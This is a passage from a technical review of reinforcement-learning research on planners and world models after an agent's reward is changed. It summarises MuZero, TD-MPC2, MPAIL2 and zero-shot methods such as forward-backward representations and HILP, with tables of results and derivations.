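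Hamrick and colleagues explain that the value head is often wrong about actions the policy rarely takes. Tree search normally avoids these actions because the prior gives them low probability. The new planner also kept the highest value it found along each branch, instead of averaging the values as tree search does. Taking the maximum favors estimates that are too high by chance, so removing the prior may not account for the whole collapse.

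The collapse also weakens an assumption behind the error bounds in the theory section, which took the old values to be exact before the edit. If the value head was already wrong by up to ε₀ under the old reward, its error under the new one can be as large as

$$\epsilon_0 + \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where δ is the largest change in the reward of any step. The first term may be large where the policy seldom went during training, and an edit may send the agent there.

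He and colleagues looked for the same weakness in MuZero's model. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness. They trained another 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they compared the discounted rewards that the agent would really receive with those that the model predicts:

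$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\;\right|$$

The error for the agent's own behavior was close to zero over short sequences but grew with their length, so the model was not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that collected its data.

He and colleagues then examined every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two environments. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to take. This pattern held in all three environments and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behavior became less varied.

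Many of those sequences are ones no sensible agent would choose. He and colleagues therefore also used the model from one stage of training to predict the rewards of the same agent's policy at another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when predicting the rewards of later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the five-step sequences may have been too short to show a difference.

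Like those later policies, a policy that suits an edited reward is unfamiliar to the model. It may be even less familiar, since the later policies still pursue the old reward. However, the measure mixes two kinds of error, because a wrong prediction can come from the hidden state or from the reward predictor. An edit that supplied an accurate new reward predictor would remove the reward predictor's errors, but the new predictor would still have to work from hidden states that the old dynamics function produces.

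### The uniform-prior test

He and colleagues next ran tree search with the agent's trained policy prior and again with a *uniform prior*, which gives every action the same probability. As a control, they repeated both searches with the true model. To isolate the model's contribution, they also removed the value head and estimated each new state's value by simulating random actions from it.

| Environment | Learned model, trained prior | Learned model, uniform prior |
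|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Beat the policy network, given enough simulations | Worked to a degree, but far worse than with the true model |
| Lunar Lander | Beat the policy network, given enough simulations | Failed completely |
| Breakout | Never beat the policy network | Failed completely |

Even with the trained prior, planning in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander gained much less with the learned model than with the true one. Switching to the uniform prior also hurt performance more with the learned model, and extra simulations did not quickly make up the difference, as they should have if the prior only sped up the search. He and colleagues infer that the trained prior also keeps the search where the model is accurate. When they checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, the search with the trained prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model's predictions along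 the simulated paths were more accurate.

Breakout is an exception. The loss from removing the prior was no larger with the learned model than with the true one, so the learned model alone can't explain why free search failed in that game. Random actions may be a poor way to estimate how good a position is.

The uniform-prior planner keeps only the world model and a reward predictor, which is close to what an engineer would have after removing the old policy and the old values. In two of the three environments, it failed even on the original reward, which its model had trained on. This shows that removing the parts that hold the old reward can leave a planner unable to perform any demanding task. It does not rule out success after an edit, because a new reward could be easier to pursue, for instance if it gave useful feedback at every step.

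### The dilemma for an edit

The prior keeps the search close to the old behavior. If the engineer removes it, much of the search goes to plans the model learned least about.

In an example calculated for this report, an agent makes eight choices in a row, each between two actions, and its policy takes the preferred action 95% of the time. In 94% of runs, the agent follows one of the 9 sequences, out of 256 possible, that depart from the preferred actions at most once. If a search tried all sequences equally often, over 96% of its tries would go to the other 247, which the policy follows in only 6% of runs. The contrast is less extreme in practice because real training data also come from earlier and more varied policies. A real search would also soon concentrate on plans that score well under the model, though these may include bad plans if the model is inaccurate.

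Averaging the trained prior with a uniform one would be a compromise. In this example, it would raise the rare action's probability from 5% to 27.5%, so the search would try new behavior sooner but still favor familiar plans. The best mixture would depend on how far the new behavior is from the old policy and how quickly the model's errors grow with that distance. These studies compare only the trained and uniform priors, not mixtures of the two.

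An accurate simulator would remove the model's errors and make a free search safer. But the breadth-first search of Hamrick and colleagues failed even with a simulator, because it still relied on the value head. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues combined the true model with a uniform prior and no value head, which worked much better than the same search with the learned model. An engineer with a simulator might therefore do best to remove both the value head and the prior, provided that the search can reach the new reward. This combination still needs a direct test, because the two studies used different tasks and planners.

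The problem may be milder in newer agents. He and colleagues caution that their results do not carry over directly to agents with additional training losses. They expect that training a model to predict observations, or to keep its hidden states consistent over time, could help it generalize when data are scarce. TD-MPC2 has a loss of the second kind, because it learns to predict its next latent state.

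In this family of planners, the prior supplies only a few of the candidate plans, so an edited agent would also try unfamiliar plans from the start. The world model's accuracy on those plans would then matter more than the prior's influence.

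## Agents that keep learning while the reward changes

After its reward is edited, a frozen agent has either a prior that suits the old behavior or a search with little to guide it. If training continues, the policy and the value head can adapt to the new reward. Planning might help in the meantime, because a planner uses the updated reward predictor immediately. The most detailed test of this uses a robot whose reward shifts throughout training.

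### A robot that infers its reward

Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, built an agent called MPAIL2 that learns to move objects with a robot arm. For each task it receives 10 to 30 demonstrations, usually as camera images and arm positions. It gets neither the demonstrator's actions nor a reward, so it must infer a reward from what it observes, an approach called *inverse reinforcement learning*.

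MPAIL2 has the same kinds of parts as TD-MPC2. Its planner runs five rounds per decision, each simulating 512 seven-step plans, about 25 of which come from the policy. With γ at 0.99, the value head still accounts for 93% of the discounted weight.

The reward predictor r scores the change from one latent state z to the next, z′. Its training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{robot}}\left[r(z,z')\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\left[r(z,z')\right] + 0.1\,G$$

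This lowers the average score of the robot's own recorded steps and raises the average score of the demonstrated steps. The term G penalizes reward functions whose slope differs from 1, which keeps the scores from growing without limit. As the robot improves, its steps look more like the demonstrations, and the reward has to change to keep separating them. This reward changes gradually and in response to what the robot does, unlike an engineer's edit, which would be sudden.

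The agent stores observations and actions but no rewards. When it trains the value head on an old step, it scores that step with the current reward predictor. An old reward can therefore persist only in the learned networks, such as the value head and a slowly updated copy of it that supplies part of the training target. Each update moves this copy 1% of the way toward the current value head, so after 300 updates only 5% of the original copy remains.

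The policy follows the reward less directly than the planner does. Han, Shen and colleagues, in *Planning from Observation and Interaction*, an earlier version of the paper, give the quantity that the policy learns to maximize. Without its bonus for varied actions, it is

$$G_t = \lambda\, Q(z_t,a_t) + (1-\lambda)\left[\,r_t + \gamma\, G_{t+1}\right]$$

MPAIL2 sets λ to 0.95, so only 5% of the first simulated reward counts directly, and the rest of its effect must come through the value head Q. The planner counts the same reward in full. If Q is slow to reflect a change in the reward, the policy will probably respond more slowly than the planner.

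### Measuring the drift and the lag

Han and colleagues studied five simulated agents that learned from images to push a block, each trained from a different random seed. They saved checkpoints during training and scored the same fixed set of steps with each checkpoint's reward predictor. They measured the reward's drift as one minus the rank correlation between the scores from checkpoints 25 iterations apart. Drift is 0 if the two rankings are identical and about 1 if they are unrelated. The reward changed quickly early in training and then settled.

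A rank correlation is unaffected by changes of scale, so this measure of drift may miss some changes that affect behavior. If the reward doubled, for example, the measured drift would be zero, but the planner's choices could change until the value head adjusted to the new scale.

Han and colleagues measured how well the policy and the planner kept up with the changing reward by comparing the policy's average plan and the planner's output with the best plan the planner had sampled. They scored all three with the planner's own objective at the checkpoint being tested, and expressed the gaps in standard deviations of the scores of random plans. While the reward was changing, the policy fell behind the best plan, and it fell further behind when the reward changed faster. The planner's output stayed closer to the best plan than the policy did.

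This comparison favors the planner because it searches for plans that score well on that objective, while the policy trains on a different target. The objective also includes the current value head. If the value head has not fully adapted to the new reward, even the best sampled plan may be poor under that reward, and neither gap would show it.

### The planner leads, then falls behind

The success rates do not depend on the planner's objective. Han and colleagues ran each checkpoint for 50 episodes with the planner, and again with the policy alone. The policy produces a distribution over actions, so they tested both the mean action and a randomly sampled one. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate across the five seeds.

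| Training iteration | Planner | Policy's mean action | Sampled policy action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 ± 25 | 22 ± 25 | 18 ± 20 |
| 200 | 70 ± 11 | 36 ± 32 | 29 ± 26 |
| 300 | 41 ± 15 | 34 ± 28 | 40 ± 21 |
| 400 | 36 ± 20 | 58 ± 37 | 69 ± 28 |
| 500 | 34 ± 12 | 63 ± 43 | 78 ± 38 |

Early in training, the planner did better than the policy in all five seeds, by about 30 percentage points. Late in training, the policy did better in four of the five. If the two were equally good, the planner would do better in all five seeds 1 time in 32, and the policy would do better in at least four about 1 time in 5. The evidence for the planner's early lead is therefore stronger than the evidence for the later reversal.

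Results also varied greatly between seeds. For the mean action at iteration 500, the success rate averaged 63% with a standard deviation of 43 points, which is close to the largest possible for that average, so at least one policy must have succeeded almost every time while at least one other failed most of the time.

Han and colleagues explain the reversal by two changes that happen together. The policy trains on data that the planner collects, and once the reward settles, it catches up and becomes competent by itself. Meanwhile the planner gets worse because its output is a weighted average of its best plans, and this average drifts away from the best single plan. For example, if one good plan passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may run into it. The two gaps crossed shortly before the success rates did. The learned reward agreed with the true return as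 well late in training as before, so they attribute the planner's decline to the search rather than to a worse reward.

Averaging may not be the cause on every robot. In another run, with a real arm, almost all the weight went to a single plan, so the planner in effect executed its best sample. Late in that run, the value head still scored the policy's mean action higher than the planner's in most states. The size of the decline also varies between experiments. In another set of results for simulated block pushing from images, the planner's success rate fell from 78% at the first checkpoint to 73% at the last, much less than the drop from 70% to 34%.

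The planner's early lead may have causes other than the moving reward. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* reports a similar gap in TD-MPC2 under a fixed reward. The policy network did about as well as the planner at making a simulated walker run. With a humanoid or a dog, the policy struggled to improve while the planner performed well, and the planner's estimated improvement over the policy's plans kept growing during training. So a policy can trail a planner because the task is hard. In MPAIL2 the gap was largest when the reward moved fastest, but the policy had also trained least then. Repeating the test with a reward that stays fixed from the start would separate the two explanations.

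*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* addresses this by training the policy to imitate the planner, using stored plans as examples. To save computation, the agent replans only 0.8% of the training samples, compared with at least 99% in similar methods. This works well under a fixed reward, but after the reward changes, most of the stored examples would still be plans for the old reward, so the policy might take longer to adjust.

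The MPAIL2 results show how quickly an agent adjusts to a new reward while it trains. At every checkpoint, the value head and the policy had already trained on rewards close to the current one, whereas a reward edit changes neither. The agent waiting beside the wrong exit in the corridor could leave once further training had lowered the old value at that exit.

Having a model does not guarantee fast adjustment. In *The LoCA Regret*, MuZero failed to adapt even in Mountain Car, a simple task where the agent drives an underpowered car up a hill. It still did much better there than Sarsa(λ), a method without a model.

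### Learning to push the other way

Han and colleagues also tested a larger and more sudden change of task. A real robot arm first learned to push a block in one direction, then received demonstrations of pushing it the opposite way. The agent kept all its networks, including the reward predictor, value head and policy, and continued training on the new task. Comparison agents learned the new task from scratch. The researchers repeated the test with a task in which the arm picked up a block and had to place it in a new direction.

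They also trained a version of the agent that has no planner and acts from its policy. This version collected all its training data without planning, unlike an agent whose planner is switched off at a checkpoint. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds, first for the best checkpoint and then for the last.

| New task | Agent | With old networks (best / last) | From scratch (best / last) |
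|---|---|---|---|
| Push the opposite way | With planner | 90 / 64 | 88 / 80 |
| Push the opposite way | Without planner | 14 / 8 | 53 / 34 |
| Pick up and place in a new direction | With planner | 94 / 47 | 53 / 43 |
| Pick up and place in a new direction | Without planner | 16 / 0 | 12 / 6 |

In pushing, the old networks clearly hurt the agent without a planner. The planning agent reached about the same best success rate with the old networks as from scratch, but it needed only 60 episodes (20 minutes) instead of 140 (50 minutes). Han and colleagues suggest that the planner can ignore the old policy's suggestions when they score poorly under the new reward and value. This is an inference from the results of the agent without a planner, since the comparison does not test the planning agent's own policy on the new task.

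The advantage of the old networks is less clear at the last checkpoint, where the planning agent succeeded in 64% of pushing trials with its old networks and 80% when trained from scratch. Han and colleagues selected the best checkpoints after evaluating them, which an engineer could not do without a reliable test of success. In the pick-and-place task, the agent without a planner did poorly with or without its old networks, so it is not clear that they harmed it.

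In another experiment, the researchers kept only the encoder and the world model, and started the reward predictor, value head and policy from scratch. The planning agent learned roughly as well as when it kept everything. Most of the benefit of transfer may therefore come from having already learned how the arm and the block move, which does not change with the direction of the push. Keeping the old value head and policy did little harm here, but the agent retrained both during the 60 episodes before its best result.

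A planner can do better than its policy and still depend on it to suggest useful plans. The earlier version of the paper stated that the planner often does not choose the policy's plans, especially early in training. This matches the results in simulated block pushing, where the policy's suggestions received less than 20% of the weight in the final plan throughout training. But in the separate run on a real arm, the planner usually executed a plan based on the policy's suggestions early on and mostly found better plans of its own later.

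### When a changing reward shapes the encoder

MPAIL2 trains its encoder and world model only to predict future latent states, whereas TD-MPC2 also trains its encoder with the reward and value losses. Han and colleagues tested TD-MPC2's design under a changing reward by letting these losses train MPAIL2's encoder too. They rescaled the losses' effect on the encoder to match that of the prediction loss, so neither could dominate.

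In four of five seeds, the encoder collapsed for part of training, mapping all the demonstrations to nearly the same point. The reward predictor could then no longer separate them from the robot's own behavior, so the agent had nothing useful to learn from. Average successes over training fell from 244 to 100, and the three seeds that stayed collapsed longest barely succeeded. The original design never collapsed.

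This is a reason to keep the reward out of the encoder when the reward will keep changing, but it is weak evidence about a single edit to a trained TD-MPC2 agent. MPAIL2 learns its reward by contrasting the robot's behavior with the demonstrations, and Han and colleagues attribute the damage to this adversarial training shaping the latent state. An engineer's new reward would not involve such training, and it could not make a frozen encoder collapse.

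A stable encoder also does not make the planner's predictions reliable. On the real arm, the error in predicted reward was 7% of the reward's spread within an episode for predictions one step ahead, and 43% for predictions seven steps ahead. Early in training, assuming that the last reward would repeat was more accurate than the planner's predictions beyond the first step.

### From curiosity to a task

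Earlier work on transfer changed the reward more. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) first trained agents with only a curiosity reward for visiting unfamiliar states, then replaced it with a task reward and continued training. Their main agent was a version of MuZero with an additional loss for predicting its own future latent states, the kind of loss that He and colleagues expected to help a model generalize.

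Walker and colleagues had agents explore the survival game Crafter for 150 million steps, then trained them on the game's 22 achievements for one million more. They used agents with and without a model in each phase. The score in the table is an average of success rates that gives extra weight to difficult achievements.

| Exploration | Task training | Score | Reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
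| With model | With model | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| With model | Without model | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Without model | With model | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Without model | Without model | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | With model | 4.4 | 8.5 |

Using a model in both phases worked best by a wide margin. But the agent with a model also explored more effectively, so part of its advantage may come from better experience rather than from planning on the new reward.

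To find out which parts mattered, Walker and colleagues carried over progressively more of the agent that had explored and trained the rest from scratch. Adding the old reward and value heads to the encoder made no difference. Adding the old policy helped, and adding the world model helped further. Adding the heads that make predictions for simulated future steps gave another small gain. Because they added the world model only after the policy, the results do not show how much it would have helped alone.

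The old policy helped here even though it had learned under a different reward, while in the robot experiment it seemed to hurt the agent that could not plan. A policy that seeks unfamiliar states may find many things that the new task rewards, but one that pushes a block the wrong way has to unlearn its main behavior. Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*. After exploration, they keep the policy for tasks such as walking, which give some reward at every step, but discard it when an arm has to find a small target, because the old behavior may carry the arm past it.

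Rajeswar and colleagues always keep the world model and discard the old value head, because they expect its estimates to be wrong in both scale and content. When they applied these rules to Plan2Explore, an existing curiosity-driven agent, its score on twelve tasks rose from 77% to 83% of a reference level. Adding a planner that combines simulated rewards with the new value head raised it to 89%. In some tasks the rules also change the policy, so the rise to 83% can't be attributed to discarding the old value head alone.

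Walker and colleagues got weaker results in two sets of robot tasks. In RoboDesk, where only the reward changed, earlier exploration made learning faster but did not improve final performance. In Meta-World, where the new tasks also had unfamiliar objects, exploring with a model gave only a small advantage, which disappeared after about 20 million of 85 million frames. Agents that had explored without a model did worse than one trained from scratch. A world model seems to transfer best when the environment stays the same, as it does after a reward edit.

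Old value heads made no difference in Crafter, but the agent had a million steps to replace their estimates, so the heads could still do harm after an edit. Walker and colleagues let their agents retrain because they expected that resetting parts without further training would ruin performance and so reveal little about what each part contributes.

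## Benchmarks of zero-shot performance on new rewards

The agents in the last section needed further training before their policies and value heads suited a new reward. A *zero-shot* agent must adapt without it. The agent trains beforehand on an enormous number of artificial tasks, and when someone specifies a reward, a short calculation selects the matching behavior. Benchmarks for such agents contain many rewards that were absent from training. However, most of the definitions these benchmarks rely on exclude planning, so the results provide little evidence about a planner whose reward predictor has been replaced.

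### Definitions that leave out planning

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, divide the problem into two stages. The agent first builds a compact representation of its environment from reward-free transitions. Once it receives a reward, it must immediately produce a good policy using only elementary computations, with no further planning or learning. They count a method as truly zero-shot if the reward is given as a formula, and call it "few-shot, zero-planning" if the reward is given as a set of states with known rewards.

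Most later work still excludes planning. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the agent learn its task from labeled states, typically 10,000 at most, and return a policy without planning. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) also exclude planning. But *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks only for "little or no additional computation", which might allow a planner that uses little compute.

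Under the strict definition, TD-MPC2 with a new reward predictor is not zero-shot, even if it never trains again. Touati and colleagues rule out model-based agents for this reason.

### From a reward to a task vector

The best-known method of this kind learns *forward-backward representations*, or FB. It starts from the *successor measure* M, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows policy π. The value of the action under any reward r is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward at s′:

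$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\, r(s')$$

A table of M for every pair of states would be far too large, so FB approximates it by a product of two learned networks:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data in state s′, and z is a *task vector* that selects one policy from a continuous family. Substituting the product into the sum moves everything that depends on the reward into a single vector:

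$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^{\top} z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\left[r(s)\,B(s)\right]$$

To find z_r, the agent multiplies the reward of each labeled state by the state's vector B(s) and averages the results. During training, each policy π_z learns to pick the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Setting z to z_r therefore gives a policy that always takes the best action under its own values for r. Such a policy is optimal, so with exact networks FB would be optimal for every reward.

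In the corridor with the swapped goals, the new reward is 1 at the right goal and 0 elsewhere, so z_r points in the same direction as that goal's B vector. If F is accurate, the agent walks right from any distance, whereas the planner with old values had to search eight steps ahead.

This training uses no external rewards, but each task vector acts as a reward, so *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* calls the method "pseudo reward-free". By design, the method has no single old reward whose values could persist, so it avoids the main problem of an edited planner.

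### Where the reward gets lost

Information about the reward can first be lost in the labels. If one state in 10,000 gives a reward and the agent sees labels for 10,000 states drawn at random, it has a 37% chance of seeing no rewarded states. The task vector is then zero, so the agent has nothing to pursue.

Information can also disappear in the vector itself. Touati and colleagues note that an exact product in a continuous environment would need vectors of infinite length. With d numbers per vector, the policies are optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the entries of B. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the reward that the values for z actually represent:

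$$R_z(s) = B(s)^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}\left[BB^{\top}\right]^{-1} z$$

When z is z_r, this is exactly the least-squares fit of r to the entries of B. FB therefore has the same limit as successor features for rewards outside the span of its features, although those features come from a model of long-term state visits instead of being chosen separately.

Least squares fits the reward more closely in common states than in rare ones, even when the rare ones matter more. In an example calculated for this report, 95% of the data comes from an ordinary state with a reward of 0.1, and 5% from a goal with a reward of 1. The only feature is −1 in the ordinary state and +1 at the goal. The fitted weight is 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 0.1 = −0.045, so the agent avoids the goal because its fitted reward is negative there and positive in the ordinary state. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward changes the weight to +0.045,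 and the agent then goes to the goal, although in an endless task this subtraction does not change which policy is best.

Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, analyze this failure. Let r̂ be the fitted reward, and let M_r and M_r̂ be the expected visits of the best policies for r and r̂. The loss from following the fitted reward is (M_r − M_r̂) · r. Since no policy earns more under r̂ than its own best policy, (M_r̂ − M_r) · r̂ is at least zero. Adding it to the loss gives

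$$\text{loss} \;\le\; (M_{\hat r} - M_r)\cdot(\hat r - r) \;\le\; \lVert M_{\hat r} - M_r\rVert_1\, \lVert \hat r - r\rVert_\infty$$

Each policy's visits sum to 1/(1−γ), so the first factor is at most 2/(1−γ), which recovers the residual term in the bound by Barreto and colleagues. The new form also shows that an error in the fitted reward does no harm if the agent still visits the same states, so a poor fit can do less harm than a close one.

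Their remedy, BLS, starts from the least-squares vector ẑ and adjusts it by gradient descent. A threshold splits the labeled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N, and the method minimizes

$$\log\sum_{s\in G} e^{-\phi(s)^{\top}z} + \log\sum_{s\in N} e^{\phi(s)^{\top}z} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\phi(s)^{\top}z-\phi(s)^{\top}\hat z\right)^2\right]$$

The first two terms raise the fitted rewards in G and lower those in N. The third term keeps the result close to the least-squares fit. In the example above, the first two terms would both push the weight from negative to positive.

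Because BLS leaves every network unchanged, any gain comes from a better translation of the reward. On one ant-maze task in the OGBench benchmark, BLS raised FB's success rate from 69.9% to 79.6%, and that of an agent with another set of features from 15.1% to 34.7%. Both agents had already learned better behavior for the task than least squares selected. BLS also improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks with frequent rewards. But on another maze, FB's success rate fell from 51.5% to 45.7%, so separating high rewards from low ones does not always help.

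### The first systematic comparison

Researchers had tested FB only on reaching goals in a few environments before Touati and colleagues compared it with ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks. One task was to move a point to each of 20 goals in a maze. The other 12 were divided equally among three simulated bodies. A walker and a quadruped had tasks such as standing, walking and running, and a cheetah had to walk and run forward and backward. All the tasks came from existing benchmarks, so the researchers did not choose them for their distance from the training tasks.

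Three exploration algorithms, RND, APS and Proto, collected the data by moving the bodies around without a task reward. For the bodies, the agents inferred each task from 10,000 labeled states. In the maze, they received the goal directly. The scores are percentages of the return of offline TD3, which was trained separately for each task on the same data with that task's rewards. FB reached 81% on average, and 85% with the RND data.

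The second-best method, with 74%, used *Laplacian* features, which change little between successive states but differ across the environment. Other features did well in some cases and failed in others. The table shows average returns with the APS data for four of the eleven methods. The inverse-curiosity features come from a network that predicts which action led from one state to the next.

| Task | FB | Laplacian | Inverse curiosity | Random features |
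|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, run | 267 | 198 | 432 | 145 |
| Cheetah, walk | 844 | 900 | 928 | 665 |
| Maze, reach a goal | 410 | 432 | 8 | 11 |
| Quadruped, stand | 924 | 963 | 248 | 966 |
| Quadruped, walk | 712 | 524 | 108 | 543 |
| Walker, run | 346 | 289 | 290 | 96 |

The maze shows that features can describe a state well and still fail to express a task. A point's x and y coordinates give its exact location, but a weighted sum of them rises steadily in one direction, so it can only send the agent toward an edge. Better features can cover many goals, even when there are only two. Touati and colleagues show that, on a ring of n positions, the sine and cosine of the position's angle are enough for the agent to reach any position optimally.

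The new goals in the maze lie close to the training tasks, because half the task vectors in training came from random goal states. The other half were random directions, in a 50-dimensional space for the walking bodies. A million training steps with 1,024 vectors each include about half a billion of these directions. By this report's calculation, a randomly chosen new direction would still typically be about 44 degrees from the nearest one. The networks must therefore generalize across large gaps between tasks, and FB's good scores are evidence that they often can. However, the test rewards are not random directions, and some may lie closer than that to the training vectors.

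Touati and colleagues warn that no agent trained with these methods can handle tasks too different from the behavior in its data. They also tuned their settings by hand on the walker with RND data, partly by watching its scores on the test tasks, so the walker results may be slightly too high.

### HILP and planning through waypoints

*Foundation Policies with Hilbert Representations* (Park, Kreiman and Levine, 2024) introduces HILP, which learns a feature vector φ(s) for every state so that the distance between two vectors approximates the number of steps between the states. It then trains a policy to move as far as possible in any given direction z of this space. To follow a new reward, the agent finds z by least squares. To reach a goal g, it can instead move in the direction φ(g) − φ(s), which it recalculates at every step.

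The reward tests used the same three bodies as Touati and colleagues, plus Jaco, a robot arm that had to reach four positions. Each environment had four tasks and data from four exploration algorithms. HILP did best overall among nine methods, including FB. None of the nine was a specialist trained on the test reward, so the result ranks the methods but doesn't measure how close any came to the best achievable return.

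The arm results also show a loss in going from reward to task vector. With the Proto data, HILP scored between 3 and 13 on the four positions when it inferred z from the reward, but 60 or 61 when it headed directly for the goal. The data and general training approach were the same, so much of the failure probably comes from compressing a rare reward into one fixed direction. Heading for the goal may also have worked better because HILP updated the direction at every step.

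Park and colleagues tested planning only on goals. Before each action, their planner looks through a sample of states from the data for a waypoint w that minimizes

$$\max\left(\lVert\phi(s)-\phi(w)\rVert,\;\lVert\phi(w)-\phi(g)\rVert\right)$$

This step picks a state roughly halfway to the goal as a waypoint. The planner then repeats the step between the agent and the waypoint, and after three rounds the agent aims for a point about an eighth of the way to the goal. The planner simulates no actions and uses no world model. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over two datasets per row, and includes a separate goal-trained agent, GC-IQL, for comparison.

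| Task | HILP | HILP with planning | GC-IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze | 48 | 62 | 56 |
| Ant in an even larger maze | 22 | 55 | 41 |
| Kitchen, from positions | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Kitchen, from images | 58 | 53 | 58 |

Planning helped most in the largest mazes, where the straight line to a distant goal may run through walls. Planning brought no gain in the kitchen, where an arm handles objects such as a kettle and a microwave, and the small drops there are within the variation between runs. So planning can correct distorted directions over long distances. The test does not cover rewards other than goals, such as penalties or target speeds, because the waypoint formula needs a goal.

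### Planning with a world model

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared HILP and four goal-conditioned methods with a planner, PLDM, across 23 datasets. The goal-conditioned methods learn policies that take a goal as input. PLDM learns an encoder h and a latent world model from data without rewards, and has neither a value head nor a policy prior. For a goal s_g it searches for the actions that minimize

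$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert h(s_g) - \hat z_t\rVert$$

where ẑ_t is the predicted latent state after t steps. Changing the task means changing only this formula.

All the tests were navigation tasks. In the first environment, which had two rooms connected by a door, a point had to reach a random position in the other room. Sobal and colleagues trained every method on three million transitions, once with ordinary data and once with data in which no trajectory passed through the door. The table gives success rates in percent.

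| Method | Good data | No trajectory through the door |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| GCIQL | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCBC | 86.0 | 8.4 |

With plentiful, good data, the planning method, PLDM, came last. When the agent had to combine separate experiences, PLDM did better than the goal-conditioned methods but far worse than HILP. It did best with scarce data, reaching almost 50% success from a few thousand transitions. It was also the only method to navigate unfamiliar mazes reliably after training on as few as five layouts. However, these tests change only the data or the environment, and the reward is always for reaching a goal.

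Sobal and colleagues ran one test that closely resembles a reward edit. A second point chased the agent along the shortest path, and the agent had to stay away from it for 100 steps. They reused the models from the two-room test without further training, reversing the sign of PLDM's formula and the direction z for HILP. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance. They could not test the goal-conditioned methods, which have no way to represent avoiding a state.

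This edit succeeded when the agent had no old value function or policy that could interfere. Had the agent ignored the edit, it would have approached the chaser and failed, so its successes are due to the new objective. The task also suits a short search, because every step away from the chaser immediately improves the score. PLDM's planner treats the chaser as standing still during each plan and corrects for its movement by replanning. The comparison included agents that stood still or moved at random but none specialized in evasion, so it can't be used to measure what fraction of the possible gain the edit achieved.

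PLDM was flexible but slow, taking 13.44 seconds to run a 200-step episode, more than 100 times as long as GCIQL's 0.12 seconds. Sobal and colleagues caution that their findings may not carry over to more complex settings, such as physical robots.

### Between a world model and a library of policies

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning that Transfers Using Random Features*, combine planning with value estimates that fit any of a wide range of rewards. Their features φ_i are the outputs of random networks. For each feature, the agent learns an estimate Q_i of its discounted total after a whole sequence of actions. When a new reward arrives, the agent fits weights w_i to it, and a planner looks for the sequence with the highest

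$$\sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s, a_0, \dots, a_{H-1})$$

Sobal and colleagues say that these estimates model the dynamics implicitly and transfer to any task that is a linear combination of them. The planner never predicts one state from another, so it avoids the errors that accumulate in a world model. The new weights apply to the entire score, including the part that covers what happens after the planned actions, so no old value remains.

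The estimates still have to assume some behavior after the last planned action, such as that of the policy that collected the data, which need not be a good one. In the corridor, an agent that wandered at random during training would reach the right-hand goal more often from squares nearer to it. These squares have higher values under the swapped rewards, so a planner with exact estimates would turn right even at a depth of one. If the data contained only walks to the left, the estimates would not favor these squares in this way.

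The random features also have to be able to express the reward. Touati and colleagues tested such features without a planner and found that they worked well for the standing quadruped but failed almost entirely in the maze.

### Behavioral foundation models since 2025

Recent papers often use the name *behavioral foundation model* for an agent that learns many behaviors without rewards and retrieves one on request. *BFM-Zero* (2025) extends FB to a humanoid robot, which can track movements or maximize a reward. It trains in a simulator and uses motion-capture data to pull its policies toward recorded human movement. Like the policy prior in a planner, this data probably makes natural behavior easier to find and unusual behavior harder, so a reward for an odd way of moving would be a harder test than one for walking.

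Other work looks for simpler features. Touati and colleagues found that features learned by predicting the next latent state performed inconsistently. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction* attributes such failures to collapse, in which different states receive nearly the same features. Adding a penalty that keeps the features distinct made this approach competitive with more complex methods such as FB. A planning agent already learns to predict latent states, so its encoder might supply usable features for a new reward if it avoids collapse.

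The standard problem also assumes that the agent observes the full state. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* relaxes this assumption and labels short histories of observations and actions instead of single states. The agent then has to infer the state that the reward depends on, and part of a new reward can also be lost in that step.

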